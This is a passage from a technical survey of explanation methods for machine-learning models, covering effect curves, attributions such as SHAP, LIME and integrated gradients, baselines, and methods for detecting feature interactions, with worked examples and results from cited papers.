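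Selbæk and Hammer tested whether the binning alone could explain SHAP's lead by binning the model's predictions directly, without an explanation method. After reweighting, this reproduced 0.781 of the variance, less than SHAP, ALE or partial dependence. They conclude that SHAP's advantage comes from its attributions. The test rules out binning as the only cause of the lead, but binning could still contribute to it.

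Reweighting also reduces SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the lead on real data comes from the size of the curves, not their shape. For seeing whether a prediction rises or falls with a feature, partial dependence works nearly as well, at least on data like these. LIME gains the most from reweighting because its default settings shrink its coefficients towards zero, which makes its curves too flat.

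It is less clear why ALE, which was designed for dependent features, did hardly better than partial dependence. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that ALE benefits from avoiding unrealistic inputs but does worse when the model has interactions, because a feature's local effect then depends on where the other features lie within each interval. They did not test this, and ALE does better than partial dependence for both functions in the table above, even though their features interact. Random error is another possible cause, because they used 20 intervals on every dataset and the smallest had about 200 training rows, or about ten per interval. Varying the number of rows and intervals could separate the two explanations.

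They also scored the rebuilt predictions against the real outcomes, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original models averaged 0.917, and an additive spline model trained directly on the outcomes reached 0.900. The sums of SHAP and partial dependence curves scored 0.895 and 0.890. ALE scored 0.870 and LIME 0.845, both below a plain linear model at 0.883. On these datasets, then, someone who sees only a complex model's single-feature curves learns about as much as they would from an additive model. The complex model's extra accuracy comes from interactions that the curves leave out.

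### Refitting gain as a sign of dependence

Reweighting also provides a check on the curves. By the theorem, when the features are independent, no set of weights can improve on the unweighted sum of partial dependence curves, apart from random error. If reweighting improves the match on held-out rows, dependence may have distorted the curves. Selbæk and Hammer call this improvement the refitting gain and express it as a percentage of the share reproduced without reweighting. Calculating it takes one more least-squares fit on curves the analyst already has.

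They measured it on synthetic data with eight features and 2,000 rows. The first row of the table gives the range over five designs with different amounts of interaction:

| Correlation between features | Gradient boosting | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1% to 0.3% | −0.3% to 0.3% | −4.1% to −1.5% | −0.4% to 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
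| 0.60 | 4.8% | 18.0% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 59.0% | 3.9% | 38.0% |

When features are independent, the gain stays near zero no matter how strong the interactions are, except in random forests, where it is negative. A gain of 1% could therefore be noise for one kind of model and a sign of dependence for another. An analyst can calibrate the check by simulating independent features, training the same kind of model on the same number of rows, and measuring the gain.

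The gain is also a poor measure of how strong the dependence is. At a correlation of 0.85, it was 59% for the neural network and 3.9% for the random forest. The unadjusted curves already reproduced 0.905 of the random forest's variance but only 0.541 of the neural network's, so the neural network's curves had more room to improve. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, without having tested it directly, that trees can't return values outside the range they learned, while a neural network's predictions can fall far outside it where there are no data.

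They estimate that leaving the curves unadjusted lowers scores by 1% to 2% for the correlations typical of real data, but their averages on the real datasets suggest a larger loss. Partial dependence's average score rose from 0.702 to 0.805 with reweighting, or about 15%, although a few very poor cases could account for much of that gain.

Other faults, such as a coarse grid or a method like LIME that shrinks its effects, can also produce a gain. Dependence between features doesn't always produce one. In the four-feature example, x1 and x4 have a correlation of 0.9, but the best weight for the x1 curve is exactly 1, so the gain is zero and the curves are correct. The gain is also zero for x2·x3 with a correlation of 0.5, but only because the partial dependence curves are flat and no weight can change them. A better sum would reproduce 64% of the variance. A clear gain is therefore a reason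 to distrust the curves, but its absence doesn't show that the features are independent or that the curves are the best available.

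## Splitting one prediction into feature contributions

An effect curve describes a model's average behaviour over a dataset, but a refused loan applicant wants to know what lowered their score. Attribution methods address that question. Different methods can give different numbers for the same model and input, even when the software computes each one correctly.

In the four-feature example f(x) = 2x1 + x2·x3, the prediction at x = (1, 2, 1, 1) is 2 + 2 = 4. Most methods compare this with the prediction at a baseline. Here the baseline is zero for every feature, which gives f = 0.

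### Gradients

The gradient of f at x is the list of slopes ∂f/∂xj. Each slope is the rate at which the prediction changes when xj moves slightly and the other features stay fixed. For a neural network, software computes the slopes by running the input through the model once and then working backwards from the output with the chain rule. In the example, the slope is 2 for x1 and 0 for x4. The slope for x2 equals x3, which is 1, and the slope for x3 equals x2, which is 2.

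A gradient measures only how a score responds to small changes in the features. If a feature has already pushed the score close to its maximum, the gradient for that feature is nearly zero, even if the feature contributed a lot to the score. A decision tree's predictions are constant within each region, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative only if it reveals something about the model that the prediction alone does not, and gives the gradient of such a piecewise constant function as an example of an uninformative explanation.

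Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, xj·∂f/∂xj. This estimates how much the prediction would fall if the feature went to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. The scores for the example are 2, 2, 2 and 0.

### Occlusion

Occlusion measures that fall directly, by replacing one feature with its baseline value and running the model again:

f(x) − f(x with xj set to its baseline)

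The scores are again 2, 2, 2 and 0, because this f is a straight line in each feature separately. For a curved function such as f(x) = x², the two methods differ. At x = 3, occlusion gives 9 and gradient × input gives 18.

The occlusion scores add up to 6, although the prediction is only 4 above the baseline. Removing either x2 or x3 eliminates the product's entire contribution of 2, so occlusion counts it twice. Occlusion can also undercount redundant features. If a model outputs 1 when at least one of two alarms is on, and both are on, removing either alarm changes nothing, so both score zero.

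### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes features in many combinations and fits a linear model to the results:

1. Draw random masks z, each a list of ones and zeros that marks every feature as kept or removed.
2. For each mask, build an input with the removed features at their baseline values, and record the model's prediction.
3. Give each mask a weight π(z) that is larger when the altered input is closer to x.
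4. Choose the coefficients w that minimise

Σ π(z)·(prediction for z − w0 − Σj wj·zj)²

where the outer sum runs over the masks. LIME usually adds a penalty that keeps the coefficients small or few. Each wj is the score of feature j.

The scores depend on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If there is no penalty and each removed feature multiplies a mask's weight by r, the fit over all 16 masks in the example gives 2 for x1, 2/(1 + r) for x2 and x3, and 0 for x4. So x2 and x3 get 1 each if all masks count equally (r = 1), and almost 2 each, as with occlusion, if only masks close to x count (r near 0).

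### Shapley values

Shapley values use the same formula as SAGE, but v(S) is the expected prediction, rather than the reduction in loss, when only the features in the set S are known.

In the example, revealing x2 before x3 doesn't change the expected prediction, and revealing it after x3 raises the prediction by 2. Each order is equally likely, so x2 and x3 each score 1.

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total change in v; features with interchangeable roles score the same; a feature that never changes v scores zero; and if v is the sum of two functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those functions. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the proof breaks v into pieces, each of which adds a fixed amount once every feature in a certain set is present. The first three conditions require each piece to be split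 equally among the features in its set, and the fourth allows the analyst to add up the results.

With marginal sampling, v in the example has two pieces: 2 for x1 alone, and 2 for x2 and x3 together. Splitting the second piece equally gives x1 to x4 scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. With conditional sampling, v has two more pieces: 1.8 for x4 alone, and −1.8 for x1 and x4 together. Splitting the last piece equally takes 0.9 from each, which is why x1 gets 1.1 and x4 gets 0.9.

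An exact calculation is rarely feasible with more than about 20 features. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), uses the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights. A mask that keeps k of the d features gets the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, k)·k·(d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With four features, masks that keep one or three get 0.25 and masks that keep two get 0.125. The fit must match the model exactly when all features are present and when none are. Over all masks, this regression gives exactly the Shapley values, and in practice software uses a sample of masks. For ensembles of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact values much faster by using the structure of the trees.

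### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, adds up slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

IGj = (xj − x′j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xj (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, software takes 20 to 300 evenly spaced points on the line, averages the gradient over them, and multiplies each average slope by the distance the feature has moved. In the example, the slope for x2 at the point αx is α, which averages ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. For x3, the average slope and the distance are both 1, so its score is also 1.

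By the chain rule, the slopes times the movements add up to the total change in f along the line, so the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) if f is smooth enough. The split depends on the path, though. If x2 reached its final value before x3 started moving, x2 would get 0 and x3 would get 2.

Shapley values and integrated gradients both split a simple product equally if the baseline is zero, but they can split other interactions differently. For f(x) = x2²·x3 at x2 = x3 = 1, Shapley values with a zero baseline give each feature ½, while integrated gradients gives x2 two thirds because the prediction changes faster with x2 than with x3 along the path from the baseline.

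| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | How fast does the prediction change if I nudge this feature? |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | How much would setting this feature to zero lower the prediction if its slope stayed the same? |
| Occlusion | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | How much does setting this feature alone to its baseline lower the prediction? |
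| LIME | 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 | Which weights best match the predictions when I remove features at random? |
| Shapley, marginal sampling | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | What does entering this feature's value add to the average prediction, averaged over all orders? |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | How much of the change from the baseline builds up through this feature on a straight path? |
| Shapley, conditional sampling | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | How much does learning this feature's value change the expected prediction, averaged over all orders? |

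An engineer who wants to know which input would change the prediction most if it drifted slightly should use the gradient, which ranks x1 and x3 equally, both above x2.

### One linear fit, many neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves that eight popular methods all fit a linear function to the model around the input. They differ in which nearby inputs they use and in what the linear function has to match. The eight include SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds noise instead of removing features.

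| Method | Nearby inputs | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus random noise | predictions |
| SmoothGrad | x plus random noise | slopes |
| Gradient | x plus noise that shrinks to zero | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | x multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × input | x multiplied by a number that approaches 1 | slopes |
| LIME | x with features removed, mostly close to x | predictions |
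| KernelSHAP | x with features removed, using Shapley weights | predictions |
| Occlusion | x with one feature removed | changes in the prediction |

It is then unsurprising that methods disagree, because a curved function has different best-fitting lines over different regions. Han and colleagues express this as a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood of x, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

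The second neighbourhood in the proof is the set of points on the line from x to the input where the explanation's error is largest. Because the explanation is a linear function, its largest error is at least as large as that of the best linear function. In the example, the gradient gives the linear function 2x1 + x2 + 2x3 − 2, which is exact at x and wrong by (x2 − 2)(x3 − 1) elsewhere. The error is 0.01 if x2 and x3 both rise by 0.1, but it is 8 at x2 = −2 and x3 = −1.

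The theorem is limited because the second neighbourhood may include inputs that no user cares about, and if the model is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. In practice, it is a reason to choose the neighbourhood before the method.

It also affects how people compare methods. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy, then changed the features each method ranked as least important. Methods that remove or scale features were best at identifying the unimportant ones when the researchers set those features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad were best when they added noise instead.

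### The recovery test

Han and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, an explanation that is a linear function should reproduce the model when the model is also linear. For a model f(x) = w1x1 + … + wdxd, methods that add noise return the weights w. The other methods, with a zero baseline, return each weight times the feature's value, w × x. These results held for 100 test cases with a linear regression on the life expectancy data.

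Suppose a model computes 2 × income + 3 × savings, and an applicant has an income of 10 and no savings. The gradient is (2, 3), while Shapley values and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give (20, 0). The second result correctly describes what contributed to the score, but someone who took it as advice would conclude that saving is pointless, when a unit of savings would raise the score more than a unit of income.

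Han and colleagues count a score of w × x, the weight times the feature's value, as a failure to recover the model. That seems too strict if the purpose is to divide up a prediction. Dividing each score by the feature's value also recovers the weight, unless the value is zero. For yes/no features, they recommend methods that remove features, since a small change to such a feature is meaningless.

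Removal-based methods can also completely miss a continuous feature's curved effect. With f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1, the prediction is zero at both the input and the baseline, so occlusion and Shapley values give zero, although the slope at x = 1 is −π.

### Why these scores can fail near the input

People often use attributions to predict what a small change would do, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't support such inferences in general. The class contains every method that meets two conditions:

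- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) minus the average prediction over the baseline inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values with marginal sampling meet both conditions. The paper leaves conditional sampling to future work. For an additive model, the conditions together fix the score of feature j as fj(xj) minus the average of fj over the baseline inputs.

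Consider two models with one feature, f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x². Both are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the first prediction to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.88.

The general proof works in the same way:

1. Pick any behaviour near the input, such as a rising line.
2. Outside that neighbourhood, continue the function with a straight piece of adjustable slope, in a region that contains some of the baseline inputs.
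3. Changing the slope changes the average over the baseline inputs, and therefore the score, without affecting the function near x. The score can take any value.
4. Build a rising function and a falling one that both score zero. Nobody who sees only the score can tell them apart.

Suppose a user has a rule for guessing from the score whether the function rises or falls. Let p be the rule's lowest probability of being right for any rising model, and q its lowest probability for any falling model. The theorem is that p + q ≤ 1, and a coin flip already achieves 1. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model responds to a feature at all. The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to include the bent functions in the proof, and neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Limiting how steep the functions can be doesn't remove the problem.

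This theorem limits what a reader can infer from Shapley values and integrated gradients, which satisfy both of its conditions. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once. It needs only a single fixed model, unlike the theorem of Caraker and colleagues, which concerns rankings that change when someone retrains the model.

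### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem covers the worst case over a rich class of models, and training isn't designed to produce models with misleading scores. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that structure in real data or in the training procedure might make the scores more useful than the theorem guarantees.

They offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also arises outside contrived functions. One is a calculation for the models f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with baseline inputs that average zero and have a mean square between ½ and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for about 30% of the models.

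The other is an experiment on ten neural networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets. It compared explanations of 20 test examples per network with the right answers, found by moving single features by up to 10% of their range. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case, both for the direction of an effect and for whether the model responded to the feature. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

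The failure on direction comes partly from using a higher score as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. In a linear model, a Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. A feature with a positive weight therefore gets a negative score whenever its value is below average, so the sign would be a poor guide to direction even in this simple case. Dividing the score by the feature's difference from its average would give the exact slope.

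This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average, since feature values rarely fall below the minimum. The experiment is still a fair test of common practice, because applied studies use the scores this way.

For an additive model, these methods recover each feature's contribution exactly, as fj(xj) minus its average, but a single score does not give the feature's slope. The functions in the proof are additive, so an analyst can know a feature's exact contribution and still not know the effect of a small change. By computing scores for many inputs and plotting them against the feature's value, the analyst can recover the whole curve of an additive model, including its slope.

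Querying the model directly is often simpler. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and a user wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or more. If three more predictions, at evenly spaced increases up to 0.05, all equal the original, the output can't have moved by more than 0.0084 in between, which rules out a change of 0.01.

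The number of predictions needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that answering a similar question about ten pixels would take about 20,000 predictions for a 90% chance of detecting an effect. For very small changes, calculating the gradient once is enough.

### Choosing a baseline

Feature contributions explain how a prediction differs from the baseline's prediction, so they depend on the choice of baseline. In the four-feature example, suppose the baseline has x3 = 1 instead of 0 and zeros elsewhere. Its prediction is still 0, but Shapley values for this single baseline and integrated gradients both change from (2, 1, 1, 0) to (2, 2, 0, 0). x3 now contributes nothing because it has the same value in the input and the baseline.

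The same effect makes a zero baseline a poor choice for most images. Zero usually means black, so integrated gradients gives black pixels a score of zero even if the model relies on a dark shape. A zero baseline can be suitable when zero means absence. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of molecular graphs, justifies its zero baseline by checking that all its networks predict "no pattern" for an all-zero input.

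An average baseline also has problems. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) notes that in medical slide images, the dataset average often favours the more common class. It instead explains slides with tumours by comparing them with patches from slides without tumours. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) observes that what counts as a neutral state is ambiguous for weather and climate models. A suitable baseline could be the average for the time of year, a reference forecast or another run of the model, depending on what the user wants to explain.

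*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses an accepted applicant as the reference when explaining loan refusals. This suits applicants who want to know what separated them from someone the lender accepted. Using the average over all applicants instead shows how they differ from a typical applicant.

The choice of baseline can strongly affect a comparison between methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a new variant of integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs. On a score where higher is better, the original method got 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The new method got 0.345, 0.325 and 0.314 with the same baselines, so its lead shrank from 0.189 with the zero image to 0.010 with the blurred copy.

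### Probability or log-odds

Feature contributions can be calculated from a classifier's probability p or its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the choice affects the scores. The same change in log-odds changes p less when p is near 0 or 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example with two redundant cues, where removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Both cues therefore look less important on the probability scale.

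Switching from log-odds to probability multiplies every slope in the gradient of a yes/no prediction by the same factor, p(1 − p), so the ranking of features stays the same. Shapley values can change more, because averaging probabilities isn't equivalent to averaging log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* gives an example where log-odds of 0 and 4 are equally likely. The average log-odds are 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

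In a model with one feature and this baseline, someone with log-odds of 1.5 gets a score of −0.5 on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale the score is +0.08, because their probability of 0.82 is 0.08 above the average. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds that the sign of a score and which feature ranks as most important can both depend on the scale, though the disagreements disappear when the overall variance is low.

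Probability suits a reader who cares about the chance of default. Log-odds better show how much evidence supports a prediction that is already almost certain. Computing contributions on both scales takes little extra computation, since KernelSHAP can reuse the same model predictions.

### What to report

Because these choices can change the scores, Sarpong and Commey propose that studies using attributions state ten things:

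1. The model, and the output it explains, including whether this is a probability or log-odds.
2. What counts as a feature, and any grouping or rescaling before display.
3. The baseline or set of reference inputs.
4. How the method replaces missing features.
5. The path, or the way of sampling sets of features.
6. Which formal properties, such as completeness, the method satisfies.
7. The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining error.
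8. Whether the explanation changes when someone randomises the model or its training data.
9. At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
10. Known weaknesses that apply to the case.

In one illustration, a lender uses TreeSHAP, with marginal sampling and 1,000 reference rows, to explain a credit model with 14 features. Income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how the method divides attribution between them.

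The list is a proposal, not an agreed standard. None of its ten items requires authors to state what readers should infer from the scores, which is the point that matters most for Bilodeau and colleagues. A lender could complete all ten and still leave an applicant believing that a positive score for income means earning more would help.

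## Finding effects that come from combinations of features

For the input x = (1, 2, 1, 1), the Shapley values of the four features in the example f(x) = 2x1 + x2·x3 are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The additive model 2x1 + 0.5x2 + x3 has the same Shapley values. But setting x2 to zero lowers the prediction by 2 in the first model, because the product x2·x3 becomes zero, and by only 1 in the second. An explanation needs a separate score for the pair x2 and x3 to distinguish these models.

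### Detecting an interaction

When features are independent, an additive share below 1 shows that a model has interactions, but not which features take part in them. In 2008 Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed the H-statistic to find out. It compares the joint partial dependence of two features with the sum of their separate curves:

H²jk = Σ [PDjk(xj, xk) − PDj(xj) − PDk(xk)]² / Σ PDjk(xj, xk)²

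The analyst first shifts all three functions to have mean zero, and the sums run over the rows of data. H is 0 if the joint partial dependence is the sum of the two separate curves. In the example, the joint partial dependence of x2 and x3 is x2·x3 and their separate curves are flat, so H is 1. For x1 and x2, the joint partial dependence is 2x1, the same as the curve for x1, so H is 0.

Another version gives each feature one score by comparing the whole prediction with the sum of the feature's own curve and the joint partial dependence of all the other features. The score is 0.45 for x2 and x3, and 0 for x1 and x4. An analyst with many features can compute these scores first, then look for pairs only among the features with high scores. The DIP decomposition can serve the same purpose.

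H measures an interaction relative to the pair's own joint effect, so even the much weaker 0.01·x2·x3 would also score 1. If neither feature matters much, the denominator is close to zero and random error can produce a high H. Reporting the numerator alone avoids both problems. H also depends on the data: if x2 and x3 had mean 2 instead of 0, H would fall to 1/3 for the same formula.

Dependent features can make H meaningless. For the function (x2 − x3)², when x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.9, H is 9.5, although its maximum is supposed to be 1. This is again because the single-feature curves average over combinations of values that almost never occur.

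H also takes a lot of computation. Computing the joint function at each of 1,000 rows takes a million predictions per pair, so software usually works with a sample of rows, which adds noise. And because H is rarely exactly zero for a trained model, the analyst needs to know how large it gets by chance. Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model, add its shuffled errors back to its predictions, and retrain the original kind of model on these new targets, which contain no interactions. Repeating this many times gives the range of H to expect by chance.

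### Giving the pair its own score

The Shapley interaction index extends Shapley values to pairs. As before, v(S) is the expected prediction given only the features in S. For features i and j and a set T of other features, let

Δij(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The index averages this over all sets T, with weights |T|!(d − |T| − 2)!/(d − 1)!. It is positive if the features add more together than separately, and negative if they are redundant. For a model that outputs 1 when at least one of two alarms is on, the index is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

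The difference is always 2 for x2 and x3, so their index is 2, and the index of every other pair is 0. But the single-feature scores are still 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the scores and the index add up to 6, while the prediction is 4. The n-Shapley values in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) remove this double counting. With n = 2, half of each pair's index is subtracted from the score of each feature in the pair, which lowers x2 and x3 from 1 to 0. This leaves 2 for x1 and 2 for the pair of x2 and x3, as in the formula.

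The number n is the size of the largest combination with its own score. Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1, and n = d gives a full decomposition of the function. If n is too small, larger interactions end up in the scores of smaller sets. Take f(x) = x1·x2·x3 at x = (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, where the whole effect of 1 belongs to the triple:

| Method | Each feature | Each pair | The triple |
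|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (n = 1) | 1/3 | no score | no score |
| n-Shapley values, n = 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | no score |
| Shapley–Taylor index, up to pairs | 0 | 1/3 | no score |
| n-Shapley values, n = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley–Taylor index is a variant that assigns larger interactions only to the largest sets it scores. The function being explained has no pair effects, so a high score for a pair can come from a larger interaction, and a negative score for a single feature can be a by-product of the method.

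Finding interactions in the model calls for marginal sampling, because conditional sampling would also give the −1.8 for x1 and x4.

For neural networks, Integrated Hessians measures interactions by applying integrated gradients to the scores that integrated gradients produces. With a zero baseline, the first application gives x2 and x3 half of the product x2·x3 each. The second splits each half equally between the feature alone and the pair. When the product is 2, the pair therefore gets only 1, and x2 and x3 keep 0.5 each. The method relies on second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in networks made of straight-line pieces, so users first have to replace those pieces with smooth curves.

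A joint partial dependence plot shows the shape of an interaction, which none of these scores do. It draws PDjk over a grid as a heatmap. For x2 and x3, PDjk is high in the two corners where the features have the same sign and low in the other two. Subtracting the two single curves leaves only the interaction, which would otherwise be hard to see next to strong single effects. If the features are dependent, a two-dimensional version of ALE avoids most of the extrapolation by using only the rows in each cell of the grid. This leaves little data per cell, an average of 2.5 rows for 1,000 rows on a 20 by 20 grid.

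### Too many combinations

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 252 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 8.3 trillion |

Testing every pair of features is easy for a table with ten features, but a 1,000-word film review has about half a million pairs of words. Testing each pair at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce about 25,000 false positives even if the model had no interactions.

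### Searching for a few strong interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing every combination of words by assuming that a few small combinations account for most of the change in a language model's output when words are masked. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX assigns the positive effect to the two words together.

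SPEX writes the output as a sum of Fourier terms. Each term belongs to a set of words, and masking one word of the set flips the term's sign. The search works as follows:

1. Choose masks that sort the terms into 256 bins, and calculate the total of each bin from the model's outputs. Do this three times with different random assignments.
2. Repeat with altered masks. If one term dominates a bin, the bin's total changes sign in a pattern that identifies the term's set of words. SPEX reads this pattern with an error-correcting code, like those that repair damaged digital messages.
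3. Subtract the terms found so far from every bin. Other terms may now dominate, so go back to step 2 until no more appear.

For an input of 467 to 973 words, this takes about 39,000 runs of the language model. Kang and colleagues masked inputs at random and measured faithfulness as R², the share of the resulting variance in the model's output that the terms reproduce. They used two small models, DistilBERT for the reviews and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for the questions.

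| Input | SPEX | LIME | Best method that lists every combination up to some size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| Questions about a paragraph, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | not feasible |
| Questions about several articles, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

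Interactions clearly improve the match, but on long inputs between 29% and 45% of the variance remains unexplained.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs because it also assumes that when a set of words interacts strongly, its subsets have strong effects too. In a check on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, dropping one word from a set with one of the strongest terms left a set that also had one of the strongest terms in over 80% of cases. ProxySPEX trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the language model's output from the mask, then extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms are enough. On four datasets, it was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear explanation.

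Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier terms. Suppose an effect of 2 occurs only if two words are both present. If s is 1 for a present word and −1 for a masked one, the effect equals ½ + ½s1 + ½s2 + ½s1·s2. A pure pair effect appears together with single-word terms of the same size, so those terms don't show that either word matters by itself.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also train trees on masked outputs, but compute the trees' exact Shapley interactions. Their method, ProxySHAP, can then add an estimated correction for the trees' errors. On 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, its interaction scores had smaller errors than those from ProxySPEX and an older regression method, often by orders of magnitude. In many of the tabular tests, the models being explained were boosted trees, which may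 favour a method built on trees, but ProxySHAP was also more accurate on other kinds of model.

The added estimate can make the result worse because, for sets of k features out of n, its random error can grow with n^(k−1). Thies and colleagues therefore recommend it only with fewer than about 30 features or with far more than n^(k−1) masks. For triples among 1,000 words, that means far more than a million masks.

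### When the assumptions fail

Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse, and their settings limit it to sets of about five words. ProxySPEX also depends on hierarchy. Its trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random sets of five features, with no effects of smaller sets. XOR is an example of the same problem, because neither feature improves the prediction alone, so a tree gains nothing from splitting on the first one.

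*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) gives conditions under which a network's interactions are provably sparse. The network must have no interactions above a certain size, its average confidence must rise as more of the input becomes visible, and masking must not reduce that confidence too sharply. According to the paper, the first condition is common because very large interactions usually reflect overfitting. But a model that correctly determines whether a long string contains an even number of ones breaks this condition without overfitting. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) tested 20 prompts per model and dataset and found that the interactions were sparse.

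Low faithfulness on new random masks is a sign that the search has missed something. High faithfulness is weaker evidence that the search found everything, because random masks remove about half the words. An effect that needs ten particular words occurs in only about one in 1,024 such masks, so it hardly affects R², even though it is fully present in the original text. Comparing the explanation's output with the model's on the unmasked input is therefore a useful additional check.

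### Recovering known grammar rules

Interaction methods can be tested on tasks where the right answer is known. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small neural networks to tell well-formed strings in artificial languages from slightly corrupted ones. The networks reached 100% accuracy, which should be possible only if they learned the grammar. In one of the languages, every opening bracket, round or square, needs a matching closing one, so a good method should find the strongest interactions between matching brackets. In the scores below, 1 means that the method always did this, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

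| Method | Removed symbols become zeros | Each bracket becomes the other type | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | not tested |

The baseline mattered more than the method. Swapping bracket types works so well as a baseline because changing one bracket of a pair breaks the string, while changing both leaves it valid. If valid strings score 1 and others 0, a matching pair has an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Changing two brackets from different pairs leaves the string invalid, so their interaction is only 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

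This baseline has no obvious equivalent in ordinary language. Jumelet and Zuidema also applied the methods to RoBERTa, a larger language model that they used to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. The scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.76, and zeros were now among the better baselines. They treated the link between each word and the word it depends on grammatically as the right answer, but RoBERTa may not use these links, so a low score could mean either that the method failed or that the links were the wrong standard.

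Later work used longer texts and human labels. For the questions about several articles, people had marked the sentences needed for each answer, and Kang and colleagues found that SPEX recovered more of these sentences than two older interaction indices did. In one case with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found combined exactly the three marked sentences. Such labels mark what a person needs to answer the question, so they are weaker evidence about the model than a grammar it has mastered.

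### Interactions reported in additive models

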